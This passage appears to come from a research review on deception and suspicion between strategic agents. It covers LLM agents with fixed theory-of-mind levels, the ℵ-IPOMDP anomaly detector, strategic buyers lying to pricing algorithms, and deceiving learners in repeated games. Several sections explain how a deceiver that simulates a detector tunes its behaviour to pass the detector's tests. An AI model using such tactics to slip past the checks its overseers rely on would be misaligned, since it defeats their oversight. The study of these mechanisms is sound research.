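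In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built agents that make such an estimate. They used Meta's language model Llama 3.3 and gave each agent a fixed level of 0, 1 or 2. In one task, two agents repeatedly chose between two options and scored only if their choices differed. When each agent could see its partner's last choice, agents one level apart scored the maximum of 75 points. Agents at the same level scored 0, and so did a level-2 agent that overestimated the sophistication of its level-0 partner.

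The adaptive agent predicts its partner's next move at each of the three levels and counts the errors at each level. One version always follows the level with the fewest errors, and scored 70 or 75 with every fixed partner. But two of these agents scored 0 together, because each kept adjusting to the other in the same way. Another version picks a level at random, favouring those with fewer errors, and two of these averaged 68 together. Mu's team tested only cooperative tasks, in which neither agent could gain by misleading the other.

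In a harder, competitive test, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and language models play rock-paper-scissors for 40 rounds against each of three programs, which reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2. They fitted a model in which the player keeps updating its beliefs about its opponent's level. By this analysis, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, adapted correctly to all three programs. People adapted well to the level-0 program, partly to the level-1 program and not to the level-2 program. This is the reverse of what over-mentalising would predict, though rock-paper-scissors has no hidden thresholds and no offers to forgo. *A neural fingerprint of adaptive mentalization*, an earlier brain-scan study, also found that most people adjust to an opponent's changing sophistication, though individuals differed widely.

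Sohail and colleagues found that, within each group, players who adapted correctly more often tended to earn slightly more, but none of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

In bargaining, an adjustable depth also gives deceivers something new to exploit. A partner in a cooperative task has no reason to hide its level, but a depth-1 sender profits by appearing to have no model of the receiver. Suppose a receiver with a threshold of 0 drops to depth 0 after three rounds with no sign of deception. A sender could offer 0.4 in those three rounds and 0.1 in the other nine, and the receiver would accept the lower offers if it took the sender to be random. The sender would keep 2.7 units more than if the receiver had stayed suspicious and held it to 0.4 throughout.

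## Detecting a deceiver one cannot model, and false alarms

A depth-0 receiver cannot represent a sender that plans around the receiver's beliefs, but it can notice that none of the senders it knows would behave the way this one does. Alon and colleagues built their 2026 model, ℵ-IPOMDP, around this possibility (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph). Their example is a parasite that looks like an ant and enters an ant colony to steal food. The guards can't recognise it by sight, but they could notice that it eats when an ant would be working.

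Bayes' rule can't produce this kind of alarm, because it only compares the types on the receiver's list with one another. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) makes the same point about Bayesian methods in general. An agent needs a separate test to find out whether any of its models is right. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) proposes one. The agent simulates what its partner would have done if the model were correct, and rejects the model if the partner's real actions differ too much from the simulated ones. The detector in ℵ-IPOMDP does much the same for every type on the receiver's list.

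### Two tests for every type

The receiver keeps 200 simulated sequences of offers for each type and adds an offer to each sequence every round. It then applies two tests to the real sender.

In the first test, the receiver compresses the real offers and each simulated sequence with gzip, a file-compression program, and compares how much they shrink. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. If the real offers shrink much more or much less than a type's simulated offers usually do, that type fails the test.

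This test can catch the repeated low offers that Bayes' rule doesn't treat as evidence against the sender being random. Only 11 of the roughly 3 trillion possible sequences consist of one offer repeated twelve times. Almost all the others are more varied, so a sender that repeats itself is unlike a typical random sender.

The second test compares the receiver's total reward so far with the totals in simulated games against each type. A type fails if the real total is too low or too high.

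A type that fails either test in any round is off the list for the rest of the game, because the model assumes that agents can't change type. When no type is left, the receiver concludes that its partner is outside its model and switches to a fixed policy that doesn't depend on its beliefs.

The deceiver knows how the detector works and can simulate it along with the rest of the receiver. Alon and colleagues allow this deliberately. They argue that a deceiver must at some point depart from the behaviour it is imitating, because a perfect imitation would gain it nothing. In the ultimatum game, a sender that perfectly imitated a random sender would give away half the money on average.

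### How strict the tests are

Each test has a sensitivity parameter, δ for compression and ω for reward. In the algorithm, a type passes the compression test if the real sequence falls between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ones. The reward test uses ω in the same way. A higher value therefore means a narrower band and a stricter test:

| Value of δ or ω | Simulated games inside the band | Chance that a sender of the right type fails one check |
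|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | middle 80 per cent | about 20 per cent |
| 0.2 | middle 60 per cent | about 40 per cent |
| 0.3 | middle 40 per cent | about 60 per cent |

The last column ignores ties, which make the tests somewhat more lenient. Ties are probably common in the compression test, because a dozen offers contain little data for gzip to compress.

Alon and colleagues describe the effect of ω inconsistently. They say in one place that a small ω narrows the reward band, and in another that high values make the detector more sensitive. The algorithm and the false-alarm plots both support the second statement.

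Under the reward test, a disguised sender has to give the receiver more to keep passing as random. A random sender's offers average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.32, so over 12 rounds they total 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. To pass as random until the end, a sender would have to give the receiver about 4.6 in total with ω at 0.1, or about 5.4 with ω at 0.3. Without the detector, the disguised sender in the earlier example gave only 1.5.

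### Permanent refusal as a threat

In the ultimatum game, the receiver's fixed policy after the alarm is to refuse every offer for the rest of the game. Game theorists call this a grim trigger, a strategy of never cooperating again after one breach of cooperation. Alon and colleagues adapted the policy from a model of irritation in a trust game. The receiver loses whatever the sender would still have offered, so the policy can help the receiver only by changing what the sender does before the alarm.

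*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* illustrates how a responder can gain from a commitment to refuse low offers, even though refusing means losing the offer. A proposer has 4 units to divide. If the responder will accept anything, the proposer keeps all 4. If the responder is committed to refusing anything below 2, and the proposer knows this, the proposer offers 2 and the responder never has to refuse.

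The depth-1 sender can predict the receiver's commitment because it simulates the receiver's policy, including the alarm. Random senders and plain threshold senders can't, so permanent refusal doesn't deter them and only costs the receiver money.

The threat also has to be believable. After an alarm, any positive offer is still worth more to the receiver than nothing, so a receiver that replanned every round would start accepting again. A sender that foresaw this would ignore the threat. ℵ-IPOMDP avoids this by fixing the refusal in the algorithm, so the receiver stops maximising its reward once the alarm goes off. Even then, the threat weakens towards the end of the game. In round 12 no punishment can follow, so the sender can offer as little as the receiver will take.

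*Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (Myerson, 2018) is about threats between countries, but the same reasoning applies to bargaining agents. A threat's deterrent value is proportional to the chance of punishment after a provocation minus the chance of punishment without one. People who expect punishment whatever they do have no reason to behave better. A detector that often raises false alarms therefore deters less.

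### What happened to the deceivers

Alon and colleagues reran the ultimatum game with a depth-0 receiver that had the detector. The depth-1 senders still pretended to be random, but they could no longer open high and then repeat one low offer. They varied their offers to pass the compression test and raised some of them to pass the reward test. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent.

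A lower ratio doesn't mean the receiver earned more. In the earlier example, the disguised sender keeps 10.5 and the receiver gets 1.5, a ratio of 7. If the receiver accepts only the first three offers (0.4, 0.1 and 0.1) and then refuses everything, the sender keeps 2.4 and the receiver gets 0.6, a ratio of 4. The ratio falls by 43 per cent even though the receiver earns 60 per cent less.

For this reason, the receiver's own reward is a better measure of protection. Alon and colleagues tested every combination of five values per parameter, running each combination 50 times according to the text and 20 times according to a caption. They compared the receiver's average reward per round with 0.1, which they call the "sucker payoff".

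Against a sender with a threshold of 0.1, the receiver got more than 0.1 in most settings and about twice that in the best one. The caption describes the best setting as having a wide compression band and a "tighter" reward band with a small ω. But in the algorithm, a small ω makes the reward band wide, so if the caption's value of ω is correct, both tests were loose in the best setting.

With a sender with a threshold of 0.5, the receiver earned more than 0.1 only when both parameters were 0.1. At every other setting, the alarm soon ended the bargaining and left the receiver with less than 0.1, though the sender also lost heavily.

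The sender's incentives explain the early alarm. With ω at 0.3, a high-threshold sender that offered enough to pass the reward test in all 12 rounds would score only about 0.6 over the whole game. A single accepted offer of 0.1 scores 0.4, so the sender does better by taking what it can and letting the alarm go off. A low-threshold sender would score about 5.4 with the same offers, so it has much more reason to keep up the disguise, and it does so until the tests would require offers that no longer benefit it.

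The 0.1 baseline makes the detector look more useful than it is. Without the detector, the receiver seems to have got roughly 0.3 a round from the low-threshold sender and 0.15 from the high-threshold one, so a reward of 0.2 from the low-threshold sender would be a loss. Alon and colleagues also write that, compared with the unprotected game, some settings did not substantially harm the receiver and others cut its reward by more than half. The evidence that the detector reduces the deceiver's advantage is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it raises the receiver's reward.

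Which test catches the deceiver depends on the settings and the stage of the game. The reward test usually set off the alarm first, but the compression test was more likely to do so when the reward band was wide. Raising δ from 0.1 to 0.3 while keeping ω at 0.3 made the low-threshold sender fail the compression test after six rounds, sooner than with δ at 0.1. For the run with δ at 0.1, Alon and colleagues attributed the alarm to too many repeated offers in the 2024 preprint, but to low reward in the 2026 version.

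### The safest row in the zero-sum game

In the game with two payoff matrices, the depth-1 row player has the detector and is itself a deceiver. When a depth-2 opponent keeps choosing the right-hand column, the detector lets the row player recognise that this opponent is not just a noisy depth-0 player.

The row player can't use the reward test because the payoffs stay hidden until the end. It also replaces gzip with a simpler test, which compares how often the opponent chooses each column with how often the expected type would. δ is the permitted gap as a fraction of the expected frequency, so a larger δ makes this test looser. Alon and colleagues let the permitted gap vary with the round because observed frequencies are unreliable early in a game.

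Noise should quickly become an implausible explanation, because at a temperature of 0.1, a depth-0 column player convinced it was in matrix 2 and facing the bottom row would choose the right-hand column only about twice in a billion rounds. Once the alarm goes off, the row player switches to minimax, choosing the row whose worst outcome is least bad. In both matrices, this is the row an honest player would choose.

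The column player then switches to the column that gives both players 0 whatever the row player does, and the gap of 4 points a round disappears. The row player therefore can't guarantee itself more than 0 against an opponent that knows the matrix. Minimax suits this game because the row player can protect itself without giving anything up, whereas the receiver in the ultimatum game gives up its own income to punish the sender.

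### False alarms with random senders

A receiver with the detector will also meet senders that really are random. Alon and colleagues found that the receiver often mistook these senders for something outside its model and stopped bargaining. With both parameters at 0.1, the loosest setting they tested, the chance of wrongly ending the game was a little under one half, and at strict settings it rose to almost 1. They describe the detector as "overly aggressive".

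With a random sender, the detector reduced the receiver's average reward from 0.5 a round to about 0.4 at the loosest settings, and further at stricter ones. One would expect the drop to 0.4 if nearly half the games ended early, on average about halfway through.

The drop from 0.5 to 0.4 adds up to a loss of about 1.2 units for the receiver over 12 rounds. In the earlier example, the depth-2 receiver lost only about 0.27 by being cautious with random senders. The shallow receiver with an alarm therefore seems to lose several times as much as the deep one, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different temperatures.

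Part of the problem is that the alarm also responds to generosity. Suppose ω is 0.1 and a random sender opens by offering the entire unit. Fewer than one random sender in ten opens with an offer that high, so the receiver's reward will usually be above the 90th percentile, and the random type fails. The threshold types also fail because they would hardly ever offer so much. After receiving the entire unit, the receiver therefore refuses the next 11 offers. With ω at 0.3, opening offers of 0.8 and 0.9 would usually have the same effect, so more than a quarter of random senders would set off the alarm in the first round by offering too much.

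Repeated checking further raises the risk of false alarms. The detector applies two tests after every round and never reinstates a type it has ruled out. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, warn that repeatedly testing the same data and stopping at the first significant result can push the false-positive rate far above its nominal level. In a simulation in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), a test that should have given 2.5 per cent false positives in a single planned look gave 16.4 per cent when the experimenter looked after every batch.

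Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had much better results in easier conditions. Their agent watched its partner for 10,000 steps and rejected a model only if the p-value was below 0.01. When partners ignored the agent's actions, it was often close to 100 per cent correct. A receiver in the ultimatum game sees 12 offers, and at the loosest setting it rejects a type for behaviour that one in five genuine senders of that type would show.

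Their test was less reliable when partners adapted to the agent. It often accepted wrong models because the agent never acted in ways that would reveal how its partner differed from them. Its accuracy improved when the agent chose its actions at random and so saw more of its partner's responses. A receiver that has stopped refusing offers has the same difficulty. Alon and colleagues note that security systems sometimes have to probe users to confirm who they are, and that ℵ-IPOMDP doesn't do this.

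The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common deceivers are. If one sender in ten is a deceiver, the rest are random, and the alarm goes off for every deceiver and 45 per cent of random senders, about 80 per cent of alarms will be false. Even with 0.1 as the baseline, the receiver gains at most about 0.1 a round from a low-threshold deceiver and loses about 0.1 a round to a random sender. The receiver therefore avoids a net loss from using the detector only if such deceivers are at least as common as random senders.

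### Suspicion without deep reasoning

The detector can also make suspicion miscalibrated, but not through over-mentalising, as happens with the depth-2 receiver. The receiver with the detector is still at depth 0 and judges only that the offers are odd, never considering what its partner thinks. Alon and colleagues propose this as an alternative explanation of paranoia and connect it with an older theory that faulty anomaly detection can lead to delusions.

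This account fits the word "suspicion" better in one respect, because a receiver facing a random sender treats a harmless partner as a threat and gives up good offers as a result. The depth-2 receiver, by contrast, makes its worst mistake when it believes that its partner is harmless.

But the alarm shows only that the sender's behaviour doesn't fit the list, not that the sender is malicious. Inferring deception requires a further assumption, and Alon and colleagues assume that an unexpected depth is the only reason a partner might not fit. In practice, the receiver might have the wrong temperature or prior, or be unlucky. Unexpected behaviour is also harder to define at high temperatures, where every agent behaves erratically.

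The partner might also be shallower than expected. A depth-2 receiver doesn't have plain threshold senders on its list, so one could set off its alarm. If the receiver then refused every offer, the sender would keep raising its offer until it reached 0.5 or 0.9, and the receiver would refuse that too. Adding the shallower types to the list, following Camerer and colleagues' model, would prevent this kind of false alarm.

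### Changing the tests and the response

The receiver can reduce false alarms by testing less often and ignoring unusually high totals. Suppose it checks the total once, after six rounds, and raises the alarm only if it has received 1.1 or less. A random sender would pay that little in about 0.7 per cent of games. The disguised sender has paid 0.4 once and then 0.1 five times, for a total of 0.9, so the receiver catches it.

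A deceiver that knew this rule would give the receiver 1.2 over the first six rounds and then offer 0.1 in each of the other six, for a total of 1.8 instead of 1.5. To stay within the detector's own band at ω = 0.1, it would have to give about 4.6, but that band also stops many games with random senders. A receiver that raises fewer false alarms leaves more room for deception. Johari and Pekelis's p-values, which stay valid however often one looks, would let the receiver check every round at a chosen rate of false alarms, but they would not remove this trade-off.

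Alon and colleagues suggest letting the agent learn the parameters. The receiver has an exact model of a random sender, so before the game it can simulate thousands of them and measure how often each setting raises a false alarm. It has no model of a deceiver, so it would need experience with real ones to measure how often a setting misses them.

*Orchestrating Level-$K$ Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) describes a way to learn from such experience. An agent trained by reinforcement learning chooses among ready-made policies for opponents at different levels. The training optimises the agent's total reward and doesn't score how accurately it identifies opponents. This would suit the receiver, since missing a deceiver and raising a false alarm harm it by different amounts. But the method needs a realistic mix of opponents to train with, and a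 deceiver that understood the learning process could manipulate it too.

They also suggest a graded measure of confidence. The detector would report how well the behaviour fits each type instead of passing or failing it, so one odd offer wouldn't permanently rule out a random sender. However, to turn a poor fit into a probability of deception, the receiver would need to know how common deceivers are and how they behave. A graded measure would also achieve little if the receiver could only respond by refusing everything. Myerson suggests matching a continuous range of responses to finely graded conditions, so that better behaviour brings a proportionally better response.

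The response may be the easiest part to improve. Alon and colleagues suggest a warning shot, though the players would need a way to communicate. A receiver could do something similar with its refusals alone, by refusing only offers below 0.4 after an alarm. A deceiver that knew the rule would then offer 0.4, which still leaves both threshold senders a profit. Here are the receiver's approximate totals if the alarm goes off after round 6:

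| Sender | No detector | Refuses everything after the alarm | Refuses offers below 0.4 after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised as random | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Truly random | 6.0 | 3.0 | 5.7 |

The table leaves out deterrence because it assumes that the deceiver behaves the same way before the alarm in each case. The milder response is a weaker deterrent. A low-threshold sender offering 0.1 loses 0.8 a round if the receiver refuses everything, but only 0.3 if it has to raise its offer to 0.4. Even with the milder response, the receiver would earn more from this sender after the alarm than before, and the loss from a false alarm would be only about 0.3 units instead of 3.

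## How much a patient buyer can take from a learning seller

The simulations cover a few agents in one game, but research on repeated pricing has proved limits that hold for any method a seller uses to learn from a buyer's replies. The seller doesn't know how much the buyer values the item, so the buyer can refuse a good price to bring later prices down, much as a receiver refuses a threshold sender's offers.

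Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) introduced the problem in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, with online advertising in mind. Websites sell advertising space in automated auctions, many of which attract only one bidder. That bidder only has to meet the seller's minimum price. The same advertiser may come back thousands of times a day, so the seller can learn from its replies.

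### Prices, refusals and strategic regret

In each of *T* rounds, the seller names a price between 0 and 1 and the buyer accepts or refuses. The item is worth *v* to the buyer in every round, and only the buyer knows *v*. If the buyer accepts, the seller earns the price and the buyer gains *v* minus the price. The seller announces its pricing rule before the first round, and the buyer then chooses the replies that earn it the most. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) defines a lie as the buyer's refusal of a price below *v*.

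Standard learning algorithms aim for low regret, meaning that the seller earns nearly as much as the best fixed price would have earned given the buyer's actual replies. Amin and colleagues point out that this measure is useless against a buyer that lies. Suppose *v* is 0.8 and the buyer refuses everything above 0.05. The algorithm soon learns to charge about 0.05. Its regret is low because no higher price would have sold anything, but the seller earns only about 0.05 a round from a buyer that would have paid 0.8.

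Their alternative, strategic regret, compares the seller's revenue with what it could have earned by knowing *v* and charging it every time:

strategic regret = *Tv* − the sum of all accepted prices

In the example, strategic regret is about 0.75 per round. Under a good pricing rule, strategic regret grows more slowly than *T* for every *v*, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

### Why the seller needs an impatient buyer

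The buyer's patience is its discount factor γ, while the seller values all rounds equally. The sum of the buyer's weights for all *T* rounds is its effective horizon:

T_γ = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(*T*−1)

In a long game, the effective horizon is 4 rounds when γ is 0.75 and 20 rounds when γ is 0.95. For a buyer that doesn't discount, it is *T*.

Amin and colleagues proved that every pricing rule has a strategic regret of at least T_γ/12 against some buyer. If the buyer is as patient as the seller, this bound is *T*/12, so the seller's average loss is at least 1/12 per round, however long the game lasts.

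An example with two values shows why. Suppose *v* is either 0.5 or 1, and a low-value buyer buys in a share *q* of the rounds. The low-value buyer pays at most 0.5 per purchase on average, so the seller's regret with this buyer is at least 0.5(1 − *q*) per round. A high-value buyer can copy the same replies and gain at least 0.5*q* per round, and the seller loses whatever the buyer gains. For any *q*, at least one of these losses is 0.25 or more per round. The seller can make copying less attractive only by selling less to low-value buyers. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) traces the lower bound to this conflict.

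A seller can protect itself from an impatient buyer by delaying its low prices until they are worth little to the buyer, losing only a few sales. The receivers in the ultimatum game are too patient for this to work. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 12 rounds, their effective horizon is 11.4 rounds, almost the whole game.

If the buyer and seller are equally patient and the seller knows how buyers' values are distributed, the seller does best by charging one fixed price and ignoring the buyer's replies. Zuo credits this result to earlier work in economics. A seller who is more patient than the buyer can do better than the fixed price, and Vanunts and Drutsa give a method for finding that seller's best pricing rule in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*.

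### When a false refusal pays

Amin and colleagues' rule starts at a price of 1, lowers it slightly after each refusal and keeps it fixed once the buyer accepts. In a game of 10,000 rounds, each refusal lowers the price by about 1 per cent, so a buyer has to refuse about 70 times to halve it. The seller's regret is at most of the order of T_γ√*T*. But the slow descent makes the seller miss sales to honest buyers. Mohri and Muñoz Medina proved that any rule of this kind has a regret of at least about √*T*/4 with some honest buyer.

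Binary search finds an honest buyer's value much faster, but a single lie defeats it. The seller first asks 0.5, which an honest buyer with *v* = 0.8 accepts. The seller then asks 0.75 and soon closes in on 0.8. A buyer that lies by refusing 0.5 gives up a gain of 0.3 in that round. If it accepts every later price, the seller asks 0.25, 0.375 and so on, never reaching 0.5 again, and the buyer gains more than 0.3 in each of those rounds.

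Mohri and Muñoz Medina make lying more expensive by repeating a refused price for *r* rounds before lowering it. Here is a simplified case. The price is 0.5 and will stay there if the buyer accepts. If the buyer refuses it *r* times, the price drops to 0.25 for good. With *v* at 0.8, the buyer gives up 0.3 in each of the first *r* rounds and saves 0.25 in every round after that. In a long game, refusing pays when

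0.25γ^*r* > 0.3(1 − γ^*r*), or γ^*r* > 0.545

The seller can therefore deter this buyer by repeating the price for 3 rounds if γ is 0.75, for 12 if it is 0.95 and for 61 if it is 0.99. If the buyer doesn't discount, the seller has to repeat the price for about 45 per cent of the game, which would lose many sales to buyers whose true value for the item is below 0.5.

Repetition can't deter every lie, because a buyer whose value is barely above the price loses almost nothing by refusing. When γ is 0.75 and the seller repeats the price for 3 rounds, buyers with values up to 0.68 still gain by lying. With 10 rounds, only those below about 0.515 do. The seller can then treat a run of refusals as evidence that *v* is below 0.515, which is almost as informative as an honest refusal.

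### How much suspicion to build in

Mohri and Muñoz Medina added this repetition to a fast search algorithm by Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton. Each phase of the search raises the price in equal steps until the buyer refuses, and the next phase starts from the last accepted price with much smaller steps. The step shrinks from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256, so even a game of 10,000 rounds needs only about five phases, each with at most one refused price. The search goes upwards because a price slightly too high loses the whole sale, which costs the seller far more than a price slightly too low.

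If *K* is the number of phases, the strategic regret is at most

(*vr* + 1)*K* + (1 + γ)γ^*r* *T* ÷ [2(1 − γ)(1 − γ^*r*)]

The first term covers the search, including the sales lost by repeating refused prices, and grows with *r*. The second covers lies that the repetition doesn't deter, and shrinks as *r* grows. The table gives both terms for *v* = 0.8, γ = 0.75 and 10,000 rounds. A fully informed seller would earn 8,000 over those rounds.

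| Rounds at each refused price | Limit on the cost of searching | Limit on the cost of lies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 2,089 | 2,134 |
| 15 | 65 | 474 | 539 |
| 27 | 113 | 15 | 128 |
| 60 | 245 | almost 0 | 245 |

These are upper limits, so actual losses may be smaller. In this example, the seller risks far more by repeating prices too little than too much, because a lie it fails to deter can lower the price for the rest of the game, while repetition affects only five prices. Too much caution is riskier with the detector in ℵ-IPOMDP, because a single false alarm ends the bargaining.

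To choose *r* well, the seller needs to know the length of the game and an upper bound on the buyer's patience. With that knowledge, its regret is at most on the order of T_γ log *T* log log *T*.

### Treating refusals as provisional

Kleinberg and Leighton showed that even with an honest buyer, the seller's regret must grow at least as fast as log log *T*. Alexey Drutsa achieved that rate with strategic buyers in *Horizon-Independent Optimal Pricing in Repeated Auctions with Truthful and Strategic Buyers* (2017). His pricing rule also works when the seller doesn't know how long the game will last.

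To achieve this, Drutsa had to give up the rule of never charging more than a price the buyer has refused, or less than one it has accepted. The rule seems sensible because *v* never changes, but Drutsa (2017), in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, explains why it fails when the seller doesn't know how long the game will last. A buyer can lie a few times and then pay less than its value in every remaining round, so the regret grows in proportion to *T*, even if the seller repeats refused prices.

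Drutsa's rule applies the principle only to acceptances. The seller never goes below an accepted price, but it later returns to prices the buyer has refused, so a false refusal brings only a temporary discount. The seller has good reason to trust acceptances more than refusals, because a buyer can't gain from this rule by accepting a price above what the good is worth to it.

For a buyer with *v* = 0.8 and γ = 0.75, Drutsa's formula gives a regret bound of about 60 units over 10,000 rounds and 66 over a million, if the seller repeats each refused price for 8 rounds. The second paper shows that 5 rounds are enough to keep the log log *T* rate, and that when γ is 0.95, 59 are enough instead of 72. More repeats are needed than in the simplified example because the seller may raise its price after an acceptance, which makes accepting less attractive. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price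 Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) extends the result to auctions with several strategic bidders.

Zuo improved the rate by letting the buyer choose between two deals. Suppose the seller knows that *v* is between 0.375 and 1. It offers the whole item for 0.57, or 37.5 per cent of it for 0.14. (A fraction of an item could be a lower tier of service, or a chance of receiving the item.) A buyer with a value of 0.8 gains 0.23 from the first deal and 0.16 from the second, but buyers with values below about 0.69 prefer the second. As the seller's estimate improves, the smaller deal approaches the whole item, so the seller loses less and less revenue by learning, whereas every refusal of a posted price loses a whole sale.

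The seller repeats the same two deals for a number of rounds that depends on the buyer's patience. If the buyer switches between them during those rounds, the seller permanently stops selling to it. Zuo proved that no rule's regret can grow more slowly than T_γ, even with such menus.

| Seller's rule | Growth of regret | What the seller must know |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues: lower the price slowly | T_γ√*T* | length of the game |
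| Mohri and Muñoz Medina: repeat refused prices | T_γ log *T* log log *T* | length of the game, limit on patience |
| Drutsa: return to refused prices | T_γ log T_γ log log *T* | limit on patience |
| Zuo: offer two deals | T_γ | buyer's patience |

All four rules assume that *v* never changes and that the buyer makes no mistakes. Under these assumptions, the guarantees hold for every *v*, and the seller needs no prior beliefs about the buyer. But under Zuo's rule, a buyer that chose the wrong deal once by accident would lose all future trade.

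### Calibrated suspicion in equilibrium

These sellers commit to the rule they announce. Without commitment, a seller may be tempted to lower its price as soon as the buyer refuses, and the buyer knows this. Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole published the standard model of this situation in 1988. Its solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each player does as well as it can given its beliefs and the other's strategy, and starts from a correct prior and updates it by Bayes' rule wherever possible.

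*Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) analyses a version with two rounds and no discounting, where *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The prices below follow from the paper's equilibrium conditions.

| | First price | Price after acceptance | Price after refusal | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
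| Seller adapts, buyer ignores the future | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Seller adapts, buyer plans ahead | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

In the last row, buyers with values between 0.3 and 0.6 refuse the first price even though they would gain by paying it. A buyer with a value of 0.5 gains 0.2 whether it buys now or in the next round. It can't buy in both rounds, because accepting the first price raises the next one to 0.6. Economists call this the ratchet effect, a term that also describes firms that hold back because a regulator would answer good results with a harder target.

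The seller's suspicion is perfectly calibrated. It correctly takes a refusal of 0.3 to mean that *v* is below 0.6, whereas a seller that took the refusal at face value would cut the price to 0.15. Even with correct beliefs, the seller earns less than if it had ignored the buyer's replies and charged 0.5 throughout, because its ability to learn gives the buyer an incentive to refuse prices it would otherwise accept.

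Patel and colleagues also mix in naive buyers, which never plan ahead. The seller earns more from a naive buyer than from a planner, but adding some naive buyers to a population of planners lowers the seller's revenue further, to about 0.44 when 37 per cent of buyers are naive. The naive buyers' honest refusals make the planners' false ones more believable, much as random senders help hide a deceiver in the ultimatum game.

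When the game has no end, all buyers plan ahead and are fairly patient, and some may value the item at close to zero, there is an equilibrium in which the seller gives the item away in every round. Patel and colleagues show that this equilibrium disappears once some buyers are naive, and that in other equilibria the seller earns a substantial share of what it could earn with commitment.

### A reputation for stubbornness

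Refusing offers can also build a reputation for stubbornness. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modelled this in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). In their model, each bargainer may be a stubborn type that demands a fixed share and never gives in. An ordinary bargainer can make the same demand and wait, hoping the other will concede first.

Suppose both bargainers demand 60 per cent and lose 5 per cent of the value of a deal for each unit of time they wait. A bargainer gets 0.4 if it concedes, so it loses 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 for each unit of time it waits. If the other side concedes, it gets 0.6, or 0.2 more. It is therefore indifferent between waiting and conceding when the other side concedes at a rate of 0.02 ÷ 0.2, or 10 per cent per unit of time. Both concede at this rate in equilibrium.

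Each bargainer becomes more convinced that the other is stubborn the longer the other goes without conceding. If each initially believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is stubborn, that belief reaches 50 per cent after about 16 units of time and 100 per cent after about 23, by which point every ordinary bargainer has conceded. These beliefs are correct on average. Even so, an ordinary bargainer expects only 0.4 of the total value, the same as if it had conceded at once, so delay wastes a fifth of the total value for two ordinary bargainers. In the full model, ordinary bargainers can choose among many stubborn demands to imitate, and the delay disappears as stubborn types become very rare.

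Both models assume that suspicion is calibrated. The players know how common each type is and how each type behaves, and they can reason about each other to any depth. Equilibrium theory can therefore measure the losses that correct suspicion causes, but it can't describe the depth-2 receiver that mistakes a plain threshold sender for a random one. After an action that should never happen in equilibrium, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the players should believe, and the theory allows almost any belief. The detector in ℵ-IPOMDP addresses this situation.

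### Deceiving a learner in other games

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumptions of equilibrium and hidden types. One player, the optimiser, faces a learner that considers only how often the optimiser has chosen each action. In the main example, the learner always picks the action that would have earned it the most against those past choices. This would be sensible if the optimiser drew its actions at random with fixed probabilities, but the optimiser profits by choosing them in some other way.

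They define non-deceptive play as announcing a fixed strategy, which may be random, and sticking to it. The *deception bonus* is how much more the optimiser can earn with its best sequence of actions than with the best announced strategy. In the following game, the optimiser picks a row and the learner picks a column. Each cell gives the optimiser's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
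|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, slightly above 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, slightly above 0 |

The best announced strategy is to play each row half the time, which earns nothing. The optimiser can earn more by alternating rows, starting with the bottom one. Whenever it has played the bottom row once more than the top, the learner predicts the bottom row again and picks the middle column. The optimiser then plays the top row and wins 1. When the counts are equal, the learner picks the safe right column and the optimiser gets 0. Over 100 rounds the optimiser earns 51, and the learner doesn't detect the pattern because it ignores the order of past actions.

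The bonus can therefore grow in proportion to the length of the game. It can also be zero, for example when one action is best for the learner whatever the optimiser does. Ahmadi and colleagues simulated random games, with 500 trials per setting, and found a much larger average bonus in zero-sum games than in games where the players' interests could coincide.

Their main theorem shows that good deceptions are hard to compute. Even in zero-sum games, finding a sequence of actions that earns any fixed fraction of the maximum is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for all such games unless P equals NP. In one construction, the optimiser has only five actions but needs 12,901 rounds to collect its first payoff. Deception is easier to plan when the game has few actions or the learner has a short memory. If the learner remembers only its opponent's last *m* actions and the number of actions is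 fixed, the optimiser can compute a sequence that secures half the maximum, and the computing time grows polynomially with *m*.

The optimiser can also deceive a learner whose rule it doesn't know, if it has a short list of possible rules and an action that effectively clears the learner's memory. In a long game it still gets about half the maximum, minus what it loses while finding out which deception works.

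None of these learners is suspicious, but some learning algorithms are harder to exploit. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the optimiser switches actions halfway through the game, and a learner that relies on overall averages adjusts too slowly. A *no-swap-regret* learner keeps separate records for each of its own actions, so it starts collecting fresh evidence whenever it changes its action. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) cites a proof that such learners hold the optimiser to roughly what it could earn with an announced strategy, so the extra amount it can gain per round through deception shrinks towards zero.

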